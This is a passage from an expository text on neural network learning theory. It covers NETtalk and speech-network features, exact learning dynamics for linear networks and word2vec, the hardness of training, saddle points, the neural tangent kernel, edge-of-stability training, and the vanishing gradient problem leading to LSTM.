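These are percentages of phonemes, not of whole words. A network without hidden units could get more than four-fifths of the phonemes in the common words right, so the internal features account only for the improvement beyond that. The learning did involve more than memorisation, however. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that random changes of up to 0.5 in the weights had little effect, and estimated from this that each weight carries about four bits of useful information. The standard network could therefore store about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary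 takes up nearly two million. Yet a network with 120 hidden units reached 90% on the dictionary after five passes through it, which was possible only by exploiting regularities.

With 80 hidden units, the network had too many weights to interpret from a picture. Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead averaged each hidden unit's activity over each of the 79 pairings of letter and sound in the training words, such as "c" pronounced as /k/. A clustering program then joined the pairings with the most similar averages into groups, and those groups into larger ones. At the top level, the vowels separated completely from the consonants. Below that, the vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by similarity of sound.

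The procedure gave the same hierarchy, with differences in detail, for three networks trained from different random starts. Their weights had nothing obvious in common, and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit in another. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that researchers should look for consistent features in groups of units rather than in single units or connections.

The most striking result of the clustering, the separation of vowels from consonants, probably owes a good deal to the output code. The input code did not indicate which letters were vowels, but the output code used different features for vowels and consonants. /b/ is voiced, labial and a stop, and /d/ is voiced, alveolar and a stop, so their codes share two of three active features. The vowel in "father" is low, tensed and central, and shares none with either. Stress marks also went only to vowels. A network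 trained to produce such outputs will tend to separate vowels from consonants in its hidden units. The mixed arrangement at the lower levels is harder to explain in this way, since the output code did not call for grouping vowels by letter.

### Speech sounds with arbitrary labels

Elman and Zipser (1988), in *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, avoided this difficulty. They recorded one man saying nine syllables, "ba", "bi", "bu", "da", "di", "du", "ga", "gi" and "gu", 505 times in all. A program located the start of each consonant and turned the next 64 milliseconds or so into a grid of 16 frequency bands by 20 moments. In the first experiments, networks with two to six hidden units learned to name the sounds from half of the recordings. On the other half, they misidentified 16% of whole syllables, 7.9% of consonants and 1.5% of vowels. Distorting the training recordings with random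 noise reduced these error rates to 10%, 5.0% and 0.3%.

In the most relevant experiment, Elman and Zipser split each syllable into a consonant part and a vowel part. This gave 18 types of sound, because the "d" of "da" counted as a different type from the "d" of "di". Each type had a label of nine random bits, so the labels carried no information about which sounds belonged together. To see how the network's six hidden units responded to the sounds, they plotted each unit's average activity for every type.

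One hidden unit was on for all nine consonant parts and off for all nine vowel parts. Another came on only for the three kinds of "d", although the sound of a "d" varies a good deal with the vowel that follows. The task did not require the network to group these three, and the labels did not indicate that they were related. The consonant and vowel parts came from different moments of the syllable, so the distinction between them was already in the recordings. The grouping of the "d" sounds is therefore better evidence that a network can learn a phonetic category that was not given in training, though it comes from one speaker and one set of random labels.

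Elman and Zipser also trained networks without labels. Each network had to reproduce its input through a small hidden layer, which forced it to compress the sound. Some hidden units again responded mainly to vowels or to consonants, but units that represented something Elman and Zipser could not describe were also quite common. They trained another network, with eight hidden units, to reproduce 15 minutes of running speech, and had difficulty interpreting any of its features. A second network could still learn to name the nine syllables from the activity of those eight units alone, with an overall error rate of 13.5%, most of it due to "ga".

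Elman and Zipser wrote that many people, especially linguists, assumed that the representations used in perceiving language must be innate, because the data seemed too poor and learning procedures too weak to produce them. This is their own summary of an opposing view. They concluded that their networks showed that a fairly simple procedure can extract more from a small sample of speech than the argument for innateness allowed, but not that people learn these categories.

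### A case that can be solved exactly

In the 1980s nobody could calculate which features a network would learn, or when. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli calculated this for deep linear networks, in which every unit outputs just the weighted sum of its inputs. Stacking linear layers adds nothing to what a network can represent, because several linear steps in a row amount to one, but it does change how the network learns.

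The calculation begins with a table of the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training set. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into independent patterns. Each one pairs a combination of inputs with a combination of outputs, and has a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and the starting weights suitably arranged, the network learns each pattern separately, as if it had only two weights for it: a, from the input to the hidden layer, and b, from there to the output. The network's own strength for the pattern is u = ab, and the loss is

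E = ½(s − ab)²

Gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

where the unit of time takes care of the learning rate. The rate of change of u follows from the product rule:

du/dt = a·db/dt + b·da/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

Both a² and b² grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so the difference between them never changes. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, which is a reasonable approximation for small random weights. Then a² + b² = 2u, and

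du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow while u is close to zero, speeds up as u grows, and slows down again as u approaches s. On a graph this gives a long plateau followed by a sudden rise. From a starting value u₀, the time to reach half of the full strength is

t = (1/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ at one millionth, a pattern of strength 4 takes 1.9 units of time to reach half strength, and a pattern of strength 1 takes 6.9, about 3.6 times as long. The logarithm is nearly the same for both, so the difference comes mostly from the factor 1/s, and the ratio approaches four as u₀ shrinks. The hidden layer causes this difference. With a single weight w from input to output, the equation would be dw/dt = s − w, and every pattern would reach half strength at t = ln 2, whatever its strength.

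Suppose a network has to list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, each with its own input unit. The two animals can move, the two plants have roots, and each of the four has one unique property: wings, fins, bark or petals. The pattern common to the canary and the salmon has strength √3, or about 1.7, and the pattern that distinguishes them has strength 1. The network learns stronger patterns first, so it learns that both are animals before it learns that they differ. If it has fewer hidden units than patterns, it learns only the strongest patterns.

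NETtalk had gone through similar stages. Early in training it distinguished vowels from consonants but used one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. The linear theory is a plausible explanation, although NETtalk was not linear and nobody had derived its learning curve.

These equations can be used to calculate the order and timing of learning from the correlations in a training set, before training begins. Saxe and colleagues compared the calculated curves with simulations on artificial data that had a tree-like structure. The two matched reasonably well for linear networks with small random starting weights. A network with smooth nonlinear units behaved similarly on this task, but the researchers warned that the agreement probably depended on the problem.

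The theory does not cover Hinton's family trees, where the correlations between input and output favoured wrong answers for the held-out cases. It also does not name the patterns a network learns, so a person has to inspect a pattern and recognise it as "animal", as Hinton did with "generation". *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach towards nonlinear networks by treating them as assemblies of linear modules.

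### Arithmetic with words

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that learns a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers) for every word in a large body of text. The vectors became famous for analogies. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the word nearest to the result, excluding those three, is often "queen".

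Word2vec is a small network with neutral input coding like Hinton's. Each word has one input unit, and the weights leading from it are the word's vector. A second set of weights gives every word another vector for its role as a neighbour. In the most common version, the program takes a word w and a word c that occurs near it, then draws k random words as false neighbours. The network multiplies the vectors for w and c number by number and adds the results to get x. Its estimate of the probability that the neighbour is real is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training improves these estimates without giving the network any information about royalty or gender.

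Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg explained in 2014 what such training aims at, a result that *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) calls foundational. The pair w and c turns up as a real pair with frequency P(w,c), and as a false one with frequency kP(w)P(c). The best estimate of the odds is the ratio of the two, and in the network the odds are e^x. It follows that

x = ln [P(w,c) / (P(w)P(c))] − ln k

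The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Word2vec in effect factorises a huge matrix of PMI values by finding two sets of short vectors whose products reproduce it.

The formula also shows when analogies should work. Subtracting the values for "king" and "queen" with the same neighbour c gives

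(v_king − v_queen) · v_c = ln [P(c | king) / P(c | queen)]

Suppose "she" is ten times as common near "queen" as near "king", and ten times as common near "woman" as near "man". Then the vector differences "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with the vector for "she". If the two ratios match for every neighbouring word, the differences point in the same direction. On this account, the regularity is in the text and the network preserves it. The formula does not predict whether a given text has the regularity, so one has to check by counting how often words appear near each other.

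The matrix account is exact only for vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table. In practice they are much shorter, so the result depends on how the table is approximated. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) used artificial text for which the true PMI values were known. Word2vec recovered them far better than a standard factorisation of the observed table did, and the gap widened as the amount of text grew. Two modified factorisations did about as well as word2vec. These results are consistent with the matrix account, but its simplest version does not describe what word2vec achieves.

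Critics also questioned the analogies. The usual scoring rule excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Without this rule, the nearest word to king − man + woman is often "king". In 2016 the linguist Tal Linzen pointed out that the vectors for "man" and "woman" are close together, so adding their difference hardly moves the result away from "king". "Queen" may then be chosen merely because it is close to "king". A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the difference between "man" and "woman" is parallel to the difference between "king" and "queen". Success also varies widely between kinds of relationship.

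### From the finished vectors to the course of training

Levy and Goldberg described the end point of training and left open how the vectors get there. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the word2vec loss by an approximation that holds for small weights, and found that training and final performance stayed very similar. The mathematics becomes much simpler. For small x,

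ln(1 + e^(−x)) ≈ ln 2 − x/2 + x²/8

so the loss for each pair of words becomes a parabola. If a pair occurs with frequency p in the text and q among the random pairs, the lowest point is at

x = 2(p − q)/(p + q)

For a pair twice as frequent as chance, the approximation gives 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. For a pair ten times as frequent, it gives 1.64 instead of 2.30, so it understates extreme associations. The problem now resembles Saxe and colleagues' two-weight case, with a table of targets in place of s.

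Karkada and colleagues could then calculate both the course of training and the final vectors from word statistics and the training settings alone. In their solution, the model learns one independent direction after another until the vectors have no room for more. They report that each of the leading directions learned from Wikipedia corresponded to a recognisable topic. They also used the theory to describe how the more abstract directions used to complete analogies emerge during training. This goes further than the earlier accounts because the calculation can be done before training, although people still had to identify the topics afterwards by looking at the words.

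The order of learning also depends on the loss function. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* applies the same mathematics to models that predict the next word. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the model learns strong patterns first, but with a suitably weighted one it learns all of them at the same time. Practical language models mostly use a different loss, cross-entropy, for which no such exact solution is available.

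Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turned to the question that the analogy test had answered badly, whether the directions are parallel. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between two differences, such as king − queen and man − woman, which is 1 if they point the same way. Write one difference as g + h and the other as g − h, where g is the part they have in common and h, at right angles to it, is the part that changes sign. With ν for the ratio of the squared lengths, h²/g², the cosine is

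α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

The part that changes sign is exclusive-or again: it depends on whether the two concepts, here gender and royalty, agree. For a linear network with one hidden layer, and under simplifying assumptions about symmetry in the data, Yang and colleagues proved that training ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y))/(1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x and ν_y are the same ratio measured in the inputs and in the targets. If ν_x is 0.5 and ν_y is 0.08, the final cosine is 0.67. It reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets are free of the exclusive-or component.

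Earlier theories had predicted perfect alignment at the end of training, but real networks seldom reach it. Yang and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of coloured shapes, and its alignment rose and fell during training before levelling off well below 1. They also proved that common nonlinear units weaken alignment, so it should be better just before such a unit than just after. They found evidence of this in two large models, DINOv3 for images and Gemma 4 for text. Removing the nonlinear step in these models improved alignment and helped simple classifiers that had learned a concept in one context to recognise it in another. The researchers used the theory to decide where to look, but they still had to choose which concepts to look for.

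## Gradient descent and the fear of local minima

The exact solutions for linear networks and word vectors cover cases where gradient descent reaches good weights. Nobody could prove that it would do so for networks with hidden units in general, and there was a mathematical reason to doubt it.

A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss has no local minima except its lowest points, so a method that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a bad one. Hidden units destroy this property. With a strength of s = 1, the loss of Saxe and colleagues' two-weight network is

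E = ½(1 − ab)²

The loss is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but halfway between them, at a = b = 0, it is ½. The straight line between the two solutions therefore passes below the graph, so the loss is not convex. Larger networks also have non-convex losses, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections gives different weights that compute the same function. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Having many equally good solutions is harmless, but researchers worried that a non-convex loss may also have minima that are much worse than the best one.

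### Training three units is NP-complete

A result from computer science seemed to confirm that training was hard. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with n on/off inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make this network answer every example in a given training set correctly. This means that a fast method for deciding it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems believed to have none. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

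Blum and Rivest's proof translates a known NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. Given a collection of items and a list of groups of them, set splitting is the problem of deciding whether the items can be divided into two parts so that no group lies entirely within one part. The network has one input per item. It should output "no" when exactly one input is on, and "yes" when no input is on or when the inputs for a whole group are on.

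Suppose the output unit outputs "yes" only if both hidden units are on. Each single item must then turn off at least one hidden unit, which divides the items into two parts, one for each hidden unit. Neither part can contain a whole group. Each hidden unit is on when all inputs are off, so its threshold θ is negative. Each item in its part turns it off, so each of their weights is at most θ. If the part contained a whole group, the sum of the group's weights would also be at most θ, and the group would turn the unit off, although the network should output "yes". A network that fits the examples therefore gives a valid split. Conversely, a valid split gives working weights: −1 for the items in a hidden unit's part, n for all other items, and a threshold of −½. Blum and Rivest added three inputs and six examples to rule out other arrangements at the output.

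This is a worst-case result. Unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no training method can quickly find a perfect fit for every training set that this network could fit. The theorem does not imply that speech or spelling produces hard training sets. It also applies to a fixed network, and Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network or input coding might make the same examples easy to fit. For example, training the three-unit network is also NP-complete when its output unit computes XOR and its inputs may take three values. But a single perceptron that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify any examples that this network can, and a standard method finds the perceptron's weights quickly.

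Stephen Judd had shown in 1987 that training remains NP-complete for some networks even if they only have to get two-thirds of the examples right, so settling for an approximate fit does not always help. Blum and Rivest left the case of smooth units open, and later proofs covered some continuous units. Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that deciding whether any weights bring the total error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The latter problem is probably harder than any in NP. These theorems do not conflict with the success of neural networks, because none of them concerns typical data or networks with more units than they need.

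### Who expected networks to get stuck

Bounds had raised the worry about local minima in 1985, for the Boltzmann machine. Blum and Rivest wrote that backpropagation ran very slowly in practice, and that their theorem made slow training likely for any method that learns from one example at a time.

Evidence that the fear was widespread comes mainly from later accounts. In a 2015 survey in *Nature*, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton recalled that in the late 1990s people commonly thought simple gradient descent would get trapped in poor local minima. All three had defended neural networks then, so they had some reason to remember the opposition as strong. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues also wrote that people commonly believed the main difficulty was the large number of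 local minima with much higher error than the best one, but they were arguing against that belief.

Experiments gave little support to the fear of local minima. Rumelhart and colleagues had encountered a local minimum only twice in hundreds of XOR runs, and NETtalk learned from several random starts. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Oriol Vinyals and Andrew Saxe measured the loss of trained networks along the straight line from their random starting weights to their final ones. In most cases the loss fell smoothly all the way. This doesn't show that finding the solution is easy, because drawing the line requires the final weights, and gradient descent usually takes a different path.

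### A trap with one weight

Bad minima do exist, and a single smooth unit is enough to make one. Let the unit have one weight w and no bias, so that its output for an input x is σ(wx), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It has two training examples: an input of 10 with target 0, and an input of 1 with target 0.9. The loss is

E = ½σ(10w)² + ½(0.9 − σ(w))²

The loss is lowest near w = −0.21, where it is 0.11. Another minimum lies near w = 2.20, where the loss is 0.50, and a ridge near w = 0.5 separates the two. Gradient descent from w = 1 ends in the worse minimum. There the unit gets the input of 1 right but outputs almost exactly 1 for the input of 10, when it should output 0. Its response is so flat in that range that the error produces almost no slope in the loss. Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proved in the mid-1990s that for a single unit of this kind, the number of local minima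 can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

If the unit also has a bias b, which starts at zero, lowering w and raising b by the same amount leaves the answer to the input of 1 unchanged but reduces the total input that the other example produces. Continuing in this direction brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, so with this one extra parameter the bad minimum is no longer a minimum. But the slope at that point is only about three billionths. With a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent would need more than a hundred million steps to get away, so in practice the network would still look stuck.

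### Saddle points

A point where the loss is flat to first order is not always a minimum. The two-weight network has such a point at a = b = 0. The loss falls if both weights change by the same amount and rises if they change by opposite amounts, so this is a saddle point. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed in 1989 that for a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error, every flat point that is not a global minimum is a saddle. A nonconvex loss therefore need not have local minima worse than the global minimum, although their result covered only networks that compute linear functions.

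Dauphin and colleagues argued that something similar holds for practical networks, because they have so many weights. At a local minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance of all of them curving up would be one in 1,024 for ten directions and about one in 10³⁰ for a hundred. This is a simplification, but physicists had derived a more precise result for random Gaussian functions, which are smooth random landscapes with a known statistical structure. In these, flat points with high values are overwhelmingly likely to be saddles. The few local minima almost all lie close to the lowest value, because fewer directions still lead down near the bottom.

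However, a neural network's architecture and training data determine its loss function, so the function is not random. Dauphin and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on reduced versions of two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They searched for flat points and measured the curvature of the loss in every direction at each one. As in the random landscapes, flat points with higher loss had a larger share of directions that curved downwards. The curvatures did not follow the predicted distribution exactly, and a great many were close to zero. The results support the saddle-point picture, but only for small networks and the flat points that the search found.

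Saddles can still delay training. Near the saddle of the function 5x² − y², each step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.02. Starting from 0.000001, y takes 698 steps to reach 1. Newton's method, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, does worse. It jumps straight to the saddle because dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature instead. In this example, y then doubles at every step and passes 1 after 20 steps.

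Dauphin and colleagues reported better results with this method than with gradient descent on deep and recurrent networks, and considered saddles a severe obstacle. But methods that explicitly compute curvature did not become dominant. Cohen, Damian and colleagues wrote in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) that over the following decade such methods had failed to outperform adaptive methods that use only the slope. In practice, saddles were less of an obstacle than Dauphin and colleagues feared. The vanishing of error signals in networks with many layers was a separate difficulty.

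### Very wide networks

The saddle-point argument makes bad minima seem unlikely but guarantees nothing about training. A guarantee came from studying networks whose hidden layers are extremely wide. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that as the width goes to infinity, with the usual scale of starting weights, training becomes a linear problem. If θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values, the network's output is then very nearly

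f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The output is still a complicated function of the input x, but a linear function of the weights, so a squared-error loss is convex.

One can then follow the errors directly. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

and it measures how much learning from x′ changes the output for x. With r for the list of errors on the training examples and K for the table of kernel values between them, gradient descent in very small steps gives

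dr/dt = −K r

Suppose there are two examples, and K has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The sum of the two errors then shrinks as e^(−3t) and their difference as e^(−t), so both errors go to zero. For any number of examples, the training loss goes to zero as long as K gives every combination of errors a positive rate of decay.

For this to hold in a real network, K has to stay almost constant during training, which width ensures. Suppose the output is the sum of the contributions of n hidden units divided by √n. A small change in one weight then changes the output by about 1/√n times that amount. If n such weights each move by 1/√n in the right direction, the output changes by n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. With a million hidden units, a change of about 0.001 per weight is enough to fit the data, so the weights stay close to their initial values.

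In 2018 and 2019 several groups, including those of Simon Du and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, used this to prove that gradient descent brings the training loss of sufficiently wide finite networks to zero. The theorems do not conflict with Blum and Rivest's, because these networks have far more units than they need to fit the data. But the required widths were unrealistic. In an early proof by Du and colleagues, the width grew with the sixth power of the number of examples, so a thousand examples would require at least 10¹⁸ hidden units.

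The proofs also describe a kind of training in which hidden units learn almost nothing. If every weight moves by 0.001, the response of each hidden unit to a given input hardly changes. A network in this limit could not have developed Hinton's units for generation and nationality. Zhao (2026) likewise writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a theorem may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how it learns features. Simon and colleagues add that linearised networks often appear to need more training examples than real ones, and that linearising avoids the non-convexity that made training puzzling.

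The scaling, not the infinite width, prevents feature learning. If one divides the sum by n instead of √n, each weight's effect on the output is only of order 1/n, so the weights have to move by an amount of order 1 to change the output by 1, and the features change too. Researchers call this regime "rich" and the one with √n "lazy". Simon and colleagues show the difference at a finite width by repeating an experiment of Lénaïc Chizat's group, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the hidden units' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three original units. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. The lazy regime may have some practical relevance, since there is evidence that fine-tuning a language model comes close to it.

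### Step sizes that should not work

In the lazy limit, the curvature of the loss also stays almost constant. In ordinary networks it can change by a factor of several hundred, which, according to the standard theory of step sizes, should make training fail.

That theory starts from a parabola. If the loss is ½ax², its curvature is a and its slope is ax, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

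x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

The steps shrink towards the minimum if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, so for a positive curvature, a has to be less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1 the critical curvature is 20:

| Curvature | Each step multiplies x by | x after 10 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | −0.8 | 0.11 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 22 | −1.2 | 6.2 |

Above the critical value, each step jumps across the minimum and lands further up the opposite side. With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each principal direction of curvature, so the largest curvature, called the sharpness, determines whether gradient descent is stable. Since at least 1993, researchers had recommended a learning rate η of no more than 2 divided by the sharpness, and ideally 1 divided by it. Convergence proofs also relied on the sharpness staying below 2/η, because each step then reduces the loss.

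Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked sharpness as real networks trained. They computed every step from the whole training set so that random sampling would not obscure the result. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the critical sharpness at 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate more and more widely along the direction of greatest curvature, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped.

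The loss then started falling again, with many small rises along the way, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. On a parabola, the oscillation would have kept growing. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and they call the earlier rise in sharpness progressive sharpening. When they lowered the learning rate partway through another run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off at the new critical value. They found the same behaviour in networks of many designs, including a small language model. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness typically fell at the end of training.

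Keeping to the stable range would have made training extremely slow. For one standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the calculated path that gradient descent takes with infinitesimally small steps. To stay stable throughout, the learning rate would have had to be below 0.0009, and training would have taken at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, it took 329. Resetting the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, supposedly the ideal rule, did clearly worse than keeping the initial rate.

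This is a clearer case than local minima because it contradicted an expectation that researchers had stated beforehand and built into their methods. Earlier work had partly anticipated it. In 2018 Lei Wu and colleagues noticed that training ended with a sharpness of about 2/η, and in 2020 Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues in effect conjectured the whole pattern, though they had not run the experiment. The theorem about parabolas is still true, but researchers were wrong to assume that a parabola describes the loss well enough to predict what happens once the oscillations grow.

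### Why training does not diverge

In the two-weight network, gradient descent can move from a sharp region to a flatter one without ending at a higher loss. The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, and the sharpness at such a point is a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 but about 16 at a = 4 and b = ¼. With a learning rate of 0.2, the critical sharpness is 10, so gradient descent can settle at the first solution but not the second.

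Alex Damian and colleagues explained how the oscillations produce such a move. Suppose the weights swing around a central point w by an amount x, along the direction u in which the curvature is greatest. With S for the sharpness at w, the slope they encounter is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS·u + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term causes the oscillation. The last term exists because the curvature varies from place to place, so it would be zero for a parabola. It contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the swing, and a step against it lowers the sharpness. This effect grows with the size of the oscillation.

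A simplified version of an example by Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, makes this easy to follow. The loss is

L = ½yx² − εy

where y is the curvature in the x direction and the term −εy pushes it upwards. One step of gradient descent changes the two variables as follows:

x becomes (1 − ηy)x

y becomes y + η(ε − ½x²)

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, y rises by 0.05 per step while x is close to zero. Once y exceeds 20, x changes sign at every step and grows. When |x| exceeds 1, ½x² is larger than ε and y starts to fall. Once y is below 20, the oscillation in x shrinks, y rises again, and the cycle repeats. Berthier's full example adds two terms, one to damp the cycles and one to keep x from resting at exactly zero.

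### Central flows

A large network can oscillate in several directions at once, and the exact motion is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and their co-authors avoided this problem in 2024 by predicting only the average path. Averaging over the swings removes the term in x and leaves the one in x². With σ² for the average of x², the path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

While the sharpness is below 2/η there is no oscillation, and σ² is zero. At the edge, σ² has to take exactly the value that stops the sharpness from rising further:

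σ² = 2∇S·(−∇L)/|∇S|²

They call the resulting path a central flow. In the example above, the formula gives σ² = 2ε = 1, so y stops at 20 and x oscillates with a mean square of 1. The formula predicts the size of the oscillations, so there is no need to compute each one.

Cohen and colleagues compared central flows with actual training for six kinds of network, including convolutional networks and transformers, on a subset of CIFAR-10 and on a sorting task. The predicted weights generally stayed close to the real ones, and the flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. The usual approximation, which assumes infinitely small steps, took a different path once training reached the edge of stability. They extended the method to RMSProp, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They found that its oscillations steer training towards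 flatter regions, where it can take larger steps, and that removing this effect from the equations slowed training.

The predictions become less accurate with large learning rates, with networks whose units have sharp corners in their response, and often with cross-entropy loss. Calculating a central flow also takes a lot of computation, so all the tests used small networks. The derivation was informal, but Berthier has since identified conditions under which the central flow should be the exact limit of gradient descent. The loss has to be a steep valley plus a weak slope along its floor, where a smaller ε means a weaker slope. For ε = 0.0001, the weights swing across the valley from one step to the next, the sharpness rises and falls over roughly a hundred steps, and movement along the valley takes about ten thousand. As ε shrinks toward zero, these three timescales separate completely.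 Berthier presents the result as a strongly supported conjecture, not a proof, and mentions artificial examples in which the central flow fails. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a rigorous analysis, but only for one simple function constructed for the purpose.

Other models keep some of the detail that a central flow averages out. When real networks reach the edge, their sharpness overshoots 2/η and then swings back, whereas a central flow holds it at exactly that value. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the oscillation its own equation, so that the oscillation lags behind the sharpness. This reproduces the overshoot, although the timing and size of the swings do not fully match those in real networks. *Rod Flow* (2026) is another such model, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*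 (2026) tries to bring the approaches together.

All of these models explain why the sharpness stops rising, but it is still unclear why it rises. According to Simon and colleagues, there are proofs of progressive sharpening for deep linear networks but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. Cohen and colleagues found that progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Most practical training computes each step from a small random sample of the data, and the sharpness then doesn't settle at any value that one can calculate from the learning rate. Larger steps and smaller samples still lead to flatter regions, but it is not known whether a smooth average path like the central flow exists for this kind of training.

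## Deep networks, pretraining and rectified linear units

Local minima and saddle points caused less trouble than people had feared, but networks with many layers were still hard to train. In 1991, a student in Munich worked out that part of the reason lies in the arithmetic of backpropagation.

### The vanishing error signal

At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the weight of a connection and by the slope of a unit's response. For a smooth unit with output y the slope is y(1 − y), which is never more than 0.25. In a chain of ten such units joined by weights of 1, the signal that reaches the bottom is therefore at most

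0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

of the signal at the top, or about one millionth. The lowest weights hardly change, however wrong the output is.

Hochreiter analysed this effect in recurrent networks in his diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991). A recurrent network that runs for ten steps is equivalent to a ten-layer network with the same weights in every layer, so the error passes back through one layer per step. In his experiments the units' outputs mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an average slope of 0.22, and the starting weights had an average size of 0.1. Each step along a single path therefore multiplied the error by about 0.022. In a network with many units, the contributions of many paths add up, but they partly cancel because some are positive and others negative.

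Larger weights do not solve the problem. Hochreiter explained in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* that a single connection needs a weight of at least 4 to keep the signal from shrinking, but large weights push units towards 0 or 1, where the slope almost disappears. At an output of 0.98, the weight would have to be about 51. A higher learning rate does not help either, because it magnifies the influence of recent and distant inputs equally. If the factor exceeds 1, the signal explodes. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the signal to 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger.

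Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that the problem goes deeper than an unlucky choice of weights. They asked a network to store one bit of information from the start of a sequence while random noise followed. A single unit that feeds its output x back to itself can do this:

x_t = tanh(w·x_(t−1) + input)

Tanh is a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1. If w is greater than 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative. With w = 1.25 they lie at about ±0.71, and near them each step multiplies any small disturbance by 0.62. Noise therefore dies away, which makes the memory reliable. But backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the same 0.62, so after 20 steps only 0.00007 of it is left. A factor above 1 would preserve the error signal but also the noise. Bengio and his co-authors proved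 that this trade-off holds for every network that stores information in such stable states. In their experiments, even the single unit seldom learned the task on long sequences. The result explains why the recurrent networks in Bengio's thesis had relied on the recent past.

In his thesis, Hochreiter had already proposed a way to keep the error signal constant. He and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, developed it into long short-term memory (LSTM), which they published in 1997. An LSTM has storage units that add new input to their old contents, so the error signal is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step back in time. Other units multiply the input to the store by a number between 0 and 1, which lets them shut out noise. Nothing pulls the stored contents back after a disturbance, so they are not a stable state in Bengio's sense and his theorem does not apply.

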